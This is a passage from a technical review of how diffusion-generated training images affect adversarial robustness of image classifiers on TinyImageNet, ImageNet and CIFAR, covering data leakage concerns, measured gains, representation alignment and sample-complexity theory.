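| 0.3 (best) | 26.66% |

According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the run, the classifier did best when 70% of each batch came from the generator. Gowal and colleagues describe choosing the share of real images as a trade-off. A higher share keeps the batch closer to the real distribution but leaves less room for generated images that add something to the training set. With a better generator, a classifier should need fewer real images to correct for the generator's flaws.

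The three TinyImageNet runs fit this pattern. The share of real data falls as robust accuracy rises, from 0.4 with the TinyImageNet EDM to 0.3 with the ImageNet DDPM and 0.2 with the ImageNet EDM. On CIFAR-10, the blurry images from Gowal and colleagues' Gaussian model worked best with a real share of 0.8. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they picked their two TinyImageNet values, so the pattern is only suggestive.

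### Why an ImageNet generator counts as external data

RobustBench marks whether each classifier used data from outside the original training set, because such data can raise robust accuracy substantially. The generated-data recipe attracted attention partly because it didn't need outside data. Gowal and colleagues state that they limit themselves to generators trained only on the original training set, but they made an exception for TinyImageNet.

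Wang and colleagues acknowledge that TinyImageNet is the only experiment in which their generator relies on an external dataset. They used the ImageNet version there to make a fair comparison with Gowal and colleagues. This makes the comparison between the two generators fair, but not the comparison with the 21.56% baseline, whose classifier was trained on only 100,000 photographs.

A generator trained on ImageNet has learned from data outside TinyImageNet, even though TinyImageNet is, as Wang and colleagues point out, a subset of ImageNet. ImageNet contains TinyImageNet's training photographs plus more than a million others, including about 150,000 from the same 200 classes. The classifier never trains on these additional photographs, but what the generator learned from them reaches the classifier through the generated images.

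ImageNet generators are free to download, so using one is reasonable for someone who only wants a robust classifier for these 200 classes. That person could also download the ImageNet photographs, shrink them to 64 pixels and train on them directly, but neither Gowal and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report this control. Without it, we don't know whether the generator adds anything to the photographs it was trained on or is mainly an indirect way of using them. Of the three results, only the 23.40% one tests whether a generator can get more robustness out of TinyImageNet itself.

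### Whether the test images are in ImageNet's training set

If TinyImageNet's validation images come from ImageNet's training set, the ImageNet generators were trained on images later used to test the classifier, which would be a more serious problem than extra training data. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) uses the word "leakage" only for this kind of overlap between training and test data.

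The published descriptions of TinyImageNet do not settle the matter. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), the plan for a competition on this dataset, describes it only as derived from the full ImageNet challenge data. However, some indirect evidence points to the training set:

- ImageNet's validation set has exactly 50 images per class. TinyImageNet has 50 validation images and another 50 test images per class, so ImageNet's validation set could have supplied one of these groups but not both.
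- Tiny ImageNet-C is a benchmark of artificially corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, in TinyImageNet's 200 classes. According to *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), which uses uncorrupted originals supplied by the benchmark's creators, these are different ImageNet photographs from TinyImageNet's own test data. The full-size version, ImageNet-C, uses ImageNet's validation images. If Tiny ImageNet-C does too, it takes up all 50 per class, and TinyImageNet's validation images must come from somewhere else.

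The most likely source would then be ImageNet's training set, since the labels of ImageNet's test set are not public. But the argument depends on how Tiny ImageNet-C's photographs were chosen, and Oehri and colleagues contradict its premise by describing the benchmark as corrupted versions of TinyImageNet's own validation images. Matching the 10,000 validation images against ImageNet would settle the question. The search would have to compare image features instead of exact pixels, because TinyImageNet's photographs are cropped and shrunk.

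How much leakage is possible depends heavily on where TinyImageNet's validation images come from. If they come from ImageNet's validation set, some overlap with the training set would remain, because ImageNet contains duplicates. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) found that 797 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images (1.6%) also appear in its training set, pixel for pixel. At that rate, about 160 of TinyImageNet's validation images would have an exact copy in the generator's training data. These copies could add at most 1.6 points to robust accuracy, although near-duplicates, such as other pictures from the same photo shoot, could add more.

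Now suppose that all 10,000 test images come from the training set. Wang and colleagues' pool has 5,000 generated images per class, and the generator trained on about 1,280 photographs per class. If it had memorised those photographs and copied them at random, the pool would contain about four copies of each test image. Good diffusion models rarely copy so directly, but a generator can still produce images that are unusually close to its training photographs. We can't tell from the table how much of the 7.90 points this could explain.

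### Similarity between generated and test images

A related objection applies even to generators that never had access to a test image. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, argue that large generated pools inflate robust accuracy because they contain images very similar to those in the test set. They call this an "Implicit Information Advantage", since the classifier has in effect trained on near-duplicates of the test images. They attribute the similarity to sampling a huge number of images from roughly the right distribution, not to anyone using test images.

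They offer three pieces of evidence:

1. In a neural network's feature space, generated datasets are much more similar to the test set than the original training images are.
2. The test images that gain the most robustness from generated data are also the ones with the most similar generated images.
3. Training on a small fraction of the pool, for example the 1% most similar to the test images, can give about the same robustness as training on all of it.

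The third result is the most striking because 1% of a million-image pool is only 10,000 images. Pan and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks may overestimate how well robustness transfers to new images, and they call for different evaluation methods.

Users of the recipe have a good reply when the generator trained only on the classifier's own training set. Let $S$ be the training set, $G$ the generated pool and $T$ a test set drawn at random from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The pool depends on $S$ and on random noise, but not on $T$. For the classifier $f_{S,G}$ trained on both, the expected score on the test set is therefore its true robust accuracy:

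$$\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\mathrm{acc}(f_{S,G};\,T)\,\big|\,S,G\big] = \mathrm{acc}(f_{S,G};\,\mathcal{D})$$

The generator is meant to produce images from the same distribution as the test images, so the pool may well contain close matches for them, but it should contain equally close matches for any other images from that distribution. The equation fails if the test images influenced the pool, if researchers used test scores to choose their settings, or if the training and test sets share duplicates.

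This reply also changes the meaning of Pan and colleagues' evidence. A pool of millions will contain a closer match for almost any picture than a training set of 50,000, because there are more candidates. Gowal and colleagues avoided this effect on CIFAR-10 by comparing equal numbers of images. Of their DDPM images, 29.29% had their nearest neighbour in the training set and 29.17% in the test set, with the rest closest to other DDPM images. If the generator had copied its training data, far more of its images would have been closest to training images than to test images. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, produces such an imbalance, with 90.34% of its images closest to a training image and 3.91% to a test image.

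The 1% experiment selects the images most similar to the test set, so it uses information that the ordinary recipe lacks. It still shows that a classifier needs only a small part of the pool to do well on one particular set of test images. A new test set would probably need a different 1%, which is a reason to generate the whole pool. The correlation Pan and colleagues found between similarity and gain fits this reading, because extra training images should help most in the regions where they are densest.

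On TinyImageNet, the reply applies only to the 23.40% result. It does not apply to the ImageNet generators if their training data included the test images, because $G$ would then depend on $T$. Pan and colleagues' concern is therefore strongest for the two results with the largest gains.

### Evidence from newly collected images

Testing on photographs that no generator could have trained on would get around most of this dispute. Oehri and colleagues did so for ordinary accuracy. Their Tiny ImageNetV2 consists of the TinyImageNet classes from ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers collected later by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. The generator was again an EDM trained only on TinyImageNet, and they added 100,000 of its images to the 100,000 real ones. The table gives the reduction in error, in percentage points, for two small vision transformers under several training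 methods:

| Training method | DeiT-Ti, validation images | DeiT-Ti, new images | PVT-T, validation images | PVT-T, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.2 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| CutMix and Mixup | 5.9 | 6.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| AugMix | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Locality Guidance | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

CutMix, Mixup and AugMix alter or combine the training images, while Locality Guidance trains the transformer to imitate a convolutional network. Most of the benefit carries over to the new photographs in ImageNetV2. Only DeiT-Ti's baseline keeps less than half of its gain, but ImageNetV2 has just ten images per class, so each error rate on it is uncertain by about a point. The gains on the new images are not consistently smaller than those on the validation images, which suggests that similarity to the validation images is not the main source of the improvement.

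These classifiers were not adversarially trained, and Oehri and colleagues did not attack them, so the results support the reply to Pan and colleagues only by analogy. They also provide no evidence about ImageNet generators, whose gains are most in doubt. Newer work on the adversarial recipe does not always include TinyImageNet. Huang and colleagues, for example, test theirs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

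A direct test for leakage would measure the robust accuracy of all four classifiers in the main table on new photographs. Tiny ImageNetV2 would be suitable, and the images from the 2018 competition might be too, because its organisers collected 500 development and 4,500 test images themselves instead of taking them from ImageNet. If the ImageNet EDM classifier still led the TinyImageNet EDM classifier by nearly eight points, leakage could not be the main explanation, although the lead would still be a benefit of external data.

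## ImageNet: measured gains from 2021 to 2026

On ImageNet, the generator and the classifier can train on the same 1.28 million photographs, so robust accuracy can improve without external data. Much of the TinyImageNet gain may have come from such data. Researchers test on ImageNet's validation images, and apart from a few duplicates, the generators did not train on these. Two teams added generated images to the training data in 2021 and gained 0.3 and 0.86 points of robust accuracy. In 2026, Huang and colleagues gained 4.94 points with one classifier and 3.26 with another. They used four million generated images, fewer than the five million behind the 0.86-point gain, so a larger pool cannot explain the improvement.

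### ResNet-18 at 64 pixels

Sehwag and colleagues shrank ImageNet's photographs to 64×64 pixels and trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network with about 11 million weights, at ε = 2/255. To save compute, they used "free" adversarial training, which trains on the same batch several times in a row and uses each gradient computation both to strengthen the perturbation and to update the weights.

They tried images from two class-conditional generators, the diffusion model DDPM and the older BigGAN:

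| Generator | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 54.8% | 28.1% |
| BigGAN | 1 million | 54.5% | 28.2% |
| DDPM | 400,000 | 55.1% | 28.4% |

Each batch contained equal numbers of real and generated images, and the real half carried 40% of the weight in the loss. Adding the generated half doubled the training time, so some of the 0.3-point gain may come from extra computation. The gain may also be due to chance, because a robust accuracy of 28% has a sampling error of 0.2 points even on all 50,000 validation images, and Sehwag and colleagues report only one figure per setting.

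Their method had raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 55.7% with the same network. The CIFAR-10 pool had ten million generated images, 200 for every real one, while the DDPM pool for ImageNet had only 400 per class, about one for every three real ones. The choice of generator also mattered much less on ImageNet. A larger network scored 8.1 points higher on CIFAR-10 with DDPM images than with StyleGAN images, but the difference between DDPM and BigGAN on ImageNet was only 0.2 points.

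Resolution alone does not explain the small gain. Sehwag and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on two other sets of larger images, and generated images improved robust accuracy on both. For CelebA, they shrank photographs of celebrities to 64 pixels and sorted them into four classes by gender and whether the person is smiling. A million diffusion-generated images raised robust accuracy from 60.2% to 63.4% at ε = 8/255. AFHQ contains 15,000 animal faces in three classes, at ImageNet's usual resolution of 224 pixels. With 300,000 StyleGAN images, robust accuracy rose from 84.3% to 86.5% at 8/255, but only from 93.3% to 93.5% at 4/255. Generated images can therefore help at that resolution, though both datasets have far fewer classes and training images than ImageNet, and these differences could also explain the small gain.

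### Larger ResNets at full resolution

Gowal and colleagues trained two larger networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, at ε = 4/255. For the ResNet-152 results with generated images, they used five million samples from Dhariwal and Nichol's 256-pixel diffusion model, with a real share of 0.8. They limited the targeted attacks in the evaluation to the ten most likely wrong classes, presumably because trying all 999 would take too long.

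The main text of their paper reports only the 200-epoch result for ResNet-152. An appendix adds a shorter run and the smaller network:

| Classifier | Epochs | Clean accuracy, without → with generated images | Robust accuracy, without → with generated images | Robust gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 200 | 67.40% → 67.84% | 42.57% → 42.75% | 0.18 |
| ResNet-152 | 100 | 64.79% → 66.09% | 40.04% → 42.31% | 2.27 |
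| ResNet-152 | 200 | 68.74% → 68.78% | 44.44% → 45.30% | 0.86 |

The often-quoted gain of less than one point therefore depends on training length. At 100 epochs, the same network gained more than two points from the same pool.

Doubling training from 100 to 200 epochs without generated images raised robust accuracy by 4.40 points, about five times the gain from adding generated images at 200 epochs. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the standard test network starts to overfit the real images before epoch 100. With 1.28 million photographs, ResNet-152 was still learning from the real data after 100 epochs, so there was less of a data shortage for generated images to fix.

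The gain also shrank as training got longer. If the generated images had helped mainly by preventing robust overfitting, the gain should have grown, because overfitting gets worse with more passes over the same data. The generated images may instead have helped the network learn faster, and the run on real images alone later caught up. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which diffusion images were easier to classify than real ones, which would fit this explanation. But nobody has repeated these ImageNet runs often enough to rule out chance. Gowal and colleagues trained ten CIFAR-10 classifiers with identical settings and found a standard deviation of 0.39 points. If ImageNet runs vary as much, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.55 points. The 2.27-point gain is about four times that, and the 0.86-point gain is about 1.6 times.

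Gowal and colleagues say that the negligible gain for ResNet-50 agrees with their theory that classifiers with more capacity benefit more from imperfect generated images. ResNet-152 has more than twice as many weights and did gain more, but only by 0.68 points. This difference is calculated from four separate runs, so its standard deviation would be nearly 0.8 points. Capacity may well matter on ImageNet, as it does on CIFAR-10, but this comparison is weak evidence that it does.

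The high real share may also have limited the gain, because four fifths of the classifier's training used the same images as the baseline's. If an epoch contains 1.28 million images, as in ordinary ImageNet training, the 200-epoch classifier trained on each real image about 160 times and on each generated image about ten times. On TinyImageNet, Gowal and colleagues tried many real shares and did best at 0.3, but they report only one value for ImageNet, 0.8. They may have tested others and found 0.8 best, or a lower share might have given a larger gain.

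### Pretrained classifiers and a newer generator

Huang and colleagues changed both the generator and the classifier. They generated four million images with LightningDiT and started their classifiers from DINOv3, a family of vision models that Meta trained on a huge collection of unlabeled photographs. The two classifiers are ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that processes an image as patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each has nearly 90 million weights, compared with about 60 million in ResNet-152.

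They trained all the weights for 100 epochs at ε = 4/255, using TRADES with β = 10 and three PGD steps. These are averages over three runs, all measured with AutoAttack:

| Classifier | Training images | Clean accuracy | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | Real only | 71.91% | 61.31% | 49.40% | 40.01% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Real and generated | 74.40% | 65.26% | 54.34% | 43.54% |
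| ViT-B/16 | Real only | 73.75% | 63.22% | 51.62% | 53.26% |
| ViT-B/16 | Real and generated | 74.67% | 65.65% | 54.88% | 50.75% |

At 4/255, the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.44 points, so variation between runs cannot explain the gains of 4.94 and 3.26 points. Both classifiers gained more under stronger ℓ∞ attacks. ConvNeXt-B gained 2.49 points in clean accuracy, 3.95 at 2/255 and 4.94 at 4/255.

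On ImageNet, most of the gain in robust accuracy came from models keeping more of their correct predictions under attack, whereas on TinyImageNet more than half of the largest gain came from higher clean accuracy. Of the test images that ConvNeXt-B classified correctly without an attack, 68.7% stayed correct at 4/255 after training on real images alone, and 73.0% after training with generated images. For ViT-B/16, the proportion rose from 70.0% to 73.5%. If these proportions had not changed, higher clean accuracy would have raised robust accuracy by only 1.7 points for ConvNeXt-B and 0.6 for ViT-B/16.

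A fair comparison also requires equal amounts of training. Huang and colleagues describe a single 100-epoch setup for all their ImageNet classifiers, but they do not say how many images an epoch contains when they add generated ones, or what share of the images were real. They mostly follow Wang and colleagues' recipe, which keeps CIFAR-10 epochs the same length however large the pool of images is. They also report a single training time for all the ImageNet experiments, about 20 minutes per epoch on four H100 GPUs. Both details suggest that the runs with and without generated images had equal amounts of training. If an epoch had covered every real and generated image once, the runs with generated images would have trained on about four times as many images.

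It is also unclear whether Huang and colleagues used early stopping. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues' gain from a million generated images is about twice as large at the last epoch as at the best one, because the classifier trained on real images alone had overfitted by then. The ResNet-152 results suggest that overfitting is less severe on ImageNet. But a pretrained network learns the training set faster, so Huang and colleagues' real-only classifiers could have passed their peak before epoch 100.

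Huang and colleagues' baseline for ConvNeXt-B is low compared with other published results. RobustBench lists a slightly modified ConvNeXt-B with 56.14% robust accuracy at 4/255, which Naman Singh, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein trained in 2023 without generated images. This is 6.7 points above Huang and colleagues' classifier trained on real images alone, and 1.8 points above their classifier trained with generated images. The training methods differ in many ways, so this does not invalidate the gain within Huang and colleagues' own setup. But better training on real photographs can raise robust accuracy at least as much as adding generated images did, and we don't know how much generated images would add to that better baseline.

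### An attack the classifiers did not train against

The last column of the table shows accuracy under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 2.0, where colour values run from 0 to 1. The classifiers trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, so this tests whether their robustness carries over to a different kind of perturbation. An ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the change in a small part of the image. With a budget of 2.0, it can change about 16,000 of the image's 150,528 values by 4/255, or four of them across their entire range.

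Generated images raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy under this attack by 3.53 points but lowered ViT-B/16's by 2.51. The three ViT-B/16 runs with generated images varied more than the others, with a standard deviation of 1.03 points. The drop is still about four times its standard error, so it is probably real, although three runs is a small sample. Huang and colleagues do not explain why the two networks responded differently. ViT-B/16 still scored about seven points higher than ConvNeXt-B.

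A classifier can therefore gain ℓ∞ robust accuracy while becoming less robust to other attacks. Neither Gowal and colleagues nor Sehwag and colleagues report an ℓ2 result on ImageNet, so we don't know whether their classifiers had the same problem.

### Representation alignment

Adversarial training usually uses a diffusion model to generate images, but Huang and colleagues also use the model's internal features, the intermediate values it computes while removing noise. Their method, diffusion representation alignment, trains the classifier so that its features for an attacked image match the diffusion model's features for the original image.

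For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the method works as follows:

1. An attack finds a perturbed image $\hat{x}$, as in ordinary adversarial training. The classifier processes it and produces a feature vector $h_{\hat{x}}$ just before its final layer.
2. The diffusion model receives the original image with a little noise added, along with its label. Its weights are frozen, so training does not change them.
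3. The method takes the output of one of the diffusion model's middle layers and averages it over all positions in the image. The result is the target vector $d_{x,y}$.
4. A small three-layer network, $g$, translates the classifier's features into the diffusion model's feature space, because the two vectors may have different lengths and meanings.
5. The loss rewards the classifier when the translated features point in the same direction as the target.

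The full loss is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AT}} - \lambda\,\cos\big(g(h_{\hat{x}}),\,d_{x,y}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AT}}$ is the adversarial training loss, in this case TRADES, and λ weights the alignment term. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The target comes from the original image, so the attacker's perturbation cannot change it, and the classifier has to learn features that stay near the target even under attack.

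On ImageNet, the target comes from layer 14 of LightningDiT. Two of the model's feature channels have abnormally large values that would dominate the cosine, so Huang and colleagues set them to zero and renormalise the rest. They chose λ = 1.2 on CIFAR-100 and used the same value on ImageNet, so a value tuned on ImageNet might do better. Alignment makes ImageNet training about 13% slower, because the diffusion model has to process every image once. The finished classifier doesn't use the diffusion model or the translating network, so alignment doesn't slow it down.

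Alignment raised clean and robust accuracy in every ImageNet setting they tried:

| Classifier | Training images | Clean accuracy, without → with alignment | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | Real only | 71.91% → 74.53% | 49.40% → 51.77% | 40.01% → 44.65% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Real and generated | 74.40% → 76.30% | 54.34% → 56.42% | 43.54% → 47.64% |
| ViT-B/16 | Real only | 73.75% → 76.23% | 51.62% → 52.95% | 53.26% → 55.41% |
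| ViT-B/16 | Real and generated | 74.67% → 76.86% | 54.88% → 55.53% | 50.75% → 55.81% |

For ConvNeXt-B, alignment alone adds 2.37 points, generated images alone add 4.94, and the two together add 7.02, which is nearly the sum of the separate gains. For ViT-B/16, the separate gains are 1.33 and 3.26 points and the combined gain is 3.91, so they overlap more. In both cases, generated images keep most of their benefit when the classifier already uses alignment. Alignment also removes ViT-B/16's loss under the ℓ2 attack, so training on generated images does not have to cause that loss.

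Generated images improve robust accuracy mainly by making correct answers more likely to survive an attack, as the proportions above showed, while alignment does so mainly by producing more correct answers. When Huang and colleagues added alignment to ViT-B/16 with generated images, clean accuracy rose by 2.19 points and robust accuracy by only 0.65. The proportion of correct answers that survived the attack fell slightly, from 73.5% to 72.2%.

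On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues also counted how many main directions of variation in a classifier's features were needed to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. A classifier trained on real images alone needed 14. Adding generated images reduced this to 11, adding alignment instead raised it to 42, and adding both gave 15. They conclude that generated images lead the classifier to rely on a few features that generalise well, and that alignment gives it a richer set. This interpretation is reasonable, but the counts don't show that the number of directions causes the robustness.

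### Why the diffusion model's features help

A diffusion model must recognise what is in a noisy image, so small changes in detail should have little effect on its features. Huang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training a linear classifier on the frozen features. This classifier resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but was much less robust than an adversarially trained one. The features are therefore useful for guiding a classifier, but that classifier still needs adversarial training.

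On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues also tried replacing the diffusion model's features with those of DINOv3, CLIP and MAE, three vision models trained without class labels. Training collapsed within a few epochs each time, even when they reduced λ from 1.2 to 0.1. So although DINOv3 is a good starting point for the classifier, its features are a bad target during adversarial training.

In another CIFAR-10 experiment, they trained a network with the diffusion model's encoder design to classify noisy images instead of removing the noise. Aligning the classifier with this network lowered robust accuracy from 63.35% to 62.62%, while aligning it with the diffusion model raised it to 64.09%. This suggests that the gain depends on learning to generate images and that training on noisy images alone is not enough. Alignment with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator that they did not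 adapt to CIFAR-10, gave 63.60%, so a diffusion model trained on the classifier's own dataset is the better choice there.

### Training from scratch

To find out whether alignment depends on the pretrained start, Huang and colleagues also trained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet from random weights. They compare these runs with the pretrained classifiers that used generated images, so the runs from scratch presumably used them too:

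| Starting weights | Clean accuracy, without → with alignment | Robust accuracy, without → with alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.69% → 73.77% | 48.06% → 50.24% |
| DINOv3 | 74.67% → 76.86% | 54.88% → 55.53% |

Alignment raised robust accuracy by 2.18 points for the network trained from scratch, more than three times the gain for the pretrained network. A classifier that already has good features probably has less to learn from the diffusion model's features.

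Starting from pretrained weights added 6.82 points without alignment, about twice the 3.26 points that generated images added to the pretrained ViT-B/16. This is one reason to be careful about attributing high ImageNet scores to generated data. Huang and colleagues did not report training from scratch on real images alone, so their results do not show how much generated images help a network without pretraining. Gowal and colleagues' ResNets are still the main evidence on that question at full resolution.

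### Scaling up and loss oscillation

In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, the highest ImageNet score with generated images. They studied the number of generated images, the size of the classifier and the training strategy, and concluded that more generated data and larger models are both crucial for robustness at ImageNet scale.

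The score of 71.54% is slightly higher than the 71.0% that *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports for a model with a billion weights trained on about a billion real web images. The abstract reporting 71.54% gives no matching result without generated images and does not state ε, so we cannot tell from it how many points the generated images contributed. A larger classifier and a better training strategy would raise the score even without them.

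Wu and colleagues also report what they call loss oscillation, in which the training loss swung up and down instead of falling fairly steadily. This led to adversarial overfitting. They propose strategies to reduce the oscillation, but the abstract does not name them. Common ways to steady training include lowering the learning rate and averaging the weights over many training steps. Gowal and colleagues already used weight averaging in their ImageNet runs.

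Generated images nearly eliminated robust overfitting on CIFAR-10. If overfitting returns on ImageNet despite a large pool of generated images, a shortage of different images cannot be the only cause. Unstable training could also hide part of the benefit of generated data. A team that scales up its pool and classifier without correcting the instability might conclude that more images do not help.

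### Comparing the gains

These are the experiments with matching runs with and without generated images. All leave out representation alignment:

| Study | Classifier | ε | Generated images | Epochs | Robust accuracy, without → with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sehwag and colleagues | ResNet-18, 64 pixels | 2/255 | 1 million, BigGAN | 200 | 28.1% → 28.2% | 0.1 |
| Sehwag and colleagues | ResNet-18, 64 pixels | 2/255 | 400,000, DDPM | 200 | 28.1% → 28.4% | 0.3 |
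| Gowal and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 4/255 | DDPM, number not stated | 200 | 42.57% → 42.75% | 0.18 |
| Gowal and colleagues | ResNet-152 | 4/255 | 5 million, DDPM | 100 | 40.04% → 42.31% | 2.27 |
| Gowal and colleagues | ResNet-152 | 4/255 | 5 million, DDPM | 200 | 44.44% → 45.30% | 0.86 |
| Huang and colleagues | ViT-B/16, pretrained | 4/255 | 4 million, LightningDiT | 100 | 51.62% → 54.88% | 3.26 |
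| Huang and colleagues | ConvNeXt-B, pretrained | 4/255 | 4 million, LightningDiT | 100 | 49.40% → 54.34% | 4.94 |

The 200 epochs for ResNet-18 come from Sehwag and colleagues' general setup, and they do not say whether they used a different number for free adversarial training. Their results are the hardest to compare with the rest because they used smaller images, half the perturbation budget and a much smaller network.

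Gowal and colleagues and Huang and colleagues used the same ε and similar numbers of generated images, but almost everything else differed. Huang and colleagues used a newer generator and larger classifiers, started from pretrained weights, and trained with TRADES rather than the standard adversarial training that Gowal and colleagues used. The share of real images used in training may also have differed. Both teams used the same 1,000 classes, so the number of classes cannot by itself explain why one gained more than the other.

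The improvement since 2021 also looks larger if we compare only the best-known figures, 0.86 and 4.94 points. At 100 epochs, ResNet-152 gained 2.27 points and ViT-B/16 gained 3.26, a difference of about one point. This comparison is still imperfect, because 100 epochs take a pretrained network further than one that starts from random weights.

None of these teams trained the same ImageNet classifier on images from both an old and a new diffusion model. On TinyImageNet, replacing DDPM with EDM raised robust accuracy by 4.64 points, although the two training schedules may have differed. A better generator could explain much of the larger gain in 2026, but the ImageNet results do not separate the effect of the generator from the effect of the pretrained classifiers.

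## Many classes with few images each

ImageNet has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and about a quarter as many photographs in each. There are good theoretical reasons to expect this to reduce the benefit of generated images. CIFAR-100 can be used to test this, since it has 100 classes with only 500 training images each. Images from an older generator helped much less on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but images from a better generator helped about as much on both.

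### Why more classes could reduce the gain

A class-conditional generator learns what a goldfish looks like partly from photographs of goldfish and partly from images of other classes, from which it learns about water, scales and lighting. With fewer goldfish photographs, it relies more on features the classes share and learns less about unusual goldfish.

A pool of fixed size also contains fewer images of each class when there are more classes. Suppose that one in every 10,000 images of a class shows the object from behind. A million generated CIFAR-10 images include 100,000 per class, so about ten should show that view. For TinyImageNet, a million images include only 5,000 per class, and there is a 61% chance that none shows it.

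When a dataset has more classes, some of them are more alike. ImageNet has separate classes for more than 100 dog breeds, while CIFAR-10 has one class for all dogs. *DAFA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of similarity by training one robust classifier on CIFAR-10's cats and four other animal classes, and another on the same cats and four non-animal classes. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes when the other four were animals, and the highest when they were not.

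Their theory explains this by modelling two classes as Gaussian clouds whose centres differ by $2h$ in every pixel value. An attack with budget $\epsilon$ replaces $h$ with $h - \epsilon$ in the formula for the best linear classifier's error. A budget of 8/255 therefore removes a fifth of $h$ when $h$ is 40/255, but four fifths when $h$ is 10/255. Wrong labels also do more harm between similar classes, because the region around a mislabelled image is more likely to contain real images of the other class.

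However, similar classes make a classifier less robust whether or not it trains on generated images. This helps explain why robust accuracy is low on datasets with many classes, but it doesn't by itself explain why generated images would improve that accuracy only slightly.

### How much data robust learning needs

The theoretical work that Gowal and colleagues cite on the amount of data needed is by Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They study a simple problem with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each image has $d$ values and comes from a Gaussian distribution:

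$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^\star,\ \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta^\star\|_2 = \sqrt{d}, \qquad \sigma \approx c\,d^{1/4}$$

Here $\theta^\star$ is the centre of the positive class, $\sigma$ is the noise in each value, and $c$ is a small constant. Each value carries a signal of about 1, which is much smaller than the noise when $d$ is large. A classifier can still do well by adding up weak evidence from all the values. A single labelled image is enough for an error of at most 1% on unmodified images.

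Robustness takes more data, as a rough calculation shows:

1. Average $n$ training images, each multiplied by its label, to get a weight vector $w$. This equals $\theta^\star$ plus noise of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ in each value.
2. Classify a new image by the sign of its inner product with $w$. The signal contributes about $d$ to this score.
3. An attacker who shifts every value by ε in the worst direction changes the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. When noise dominates the weights, this is about $\epsilon\, d\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.
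4. The signal wins only if $\epsilon\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ is well below 1, so $n$ must be at least of the order of $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, or $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many images is enough, and that with fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ images, no learning method can produce a classifier that does much better than guessing under attack. For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore needs about $\sqrt{d}$ times as many images as ordinary learning.

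A TinyImageNet image has four times as many pixel values as a CIFAR image, so the formula requires twice as many training images at the same ε. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many values, so the formula requires seven times as many training images at the same ε, or 1.75 times as many at ImageNet's usual budget of 4/255. These ratios are only illustrative, because the model treats pixel values as independent, while neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar.

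The number of images needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every value is either −1 or +1, as in a black-and-white drawing. Linear classifiers again need many images, but a classifier that first rounds each value to −1 or +1 needs very few, because the rounding removes small perturbations. Schmidt and colleagues suggest this is why robustness is relatively easy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, under attack, their adversarially trained network scored 47% on test images, about 50 points lower than on its training images.

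Neither model has more than two classes, so the theorems do not show how the requirement grows with the number of classes. If the class centres were unrelated, a classifier would have to estimate each one separately, and the total would grow roughly in proportion to the number of classes. Real classes share features, so the growth is probably slower.

Sehwag and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on between 2,000 and 10 million StyleGAN images, using either all ten CIFAR-10 classes or only automobiles and trucks. Robust accuracy kept improving with more images in both cases. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and this loss also shrank in both cases, but it almost disappeared only with two classes. For the same total number of images, the two-class task had five times as many per class, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of classes from that of the number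 of images in each. The attack was also weak, with four PGD steps.

When real images are scarce, the classifier has more to gain from generated ones, but the generator also has less data to learn from, which lowers their value. We can't tell from theory which effect is larger, so we have to look at the results.

### Counting the generated images

The pools in these experiments differ far more in images per class than in total size. The ImageNet figures assume that the images are spread evenly over the classes:

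| Dataset | Generated images | Relative to the training set | Generated images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 million | 20 times | 100,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 million | 1,000 times | 5 million |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 million | 20 times | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 million | 1,000 times | 500,000 |
| TinyImageNet | 1 million | 10 times | 5,000 |
| ImageNet (Huang and colleagues) | 4 million | 3 times | 4,000 |
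| ImageNet (Gowal and colleagues) | 5 million | 4 times | 5,000 |

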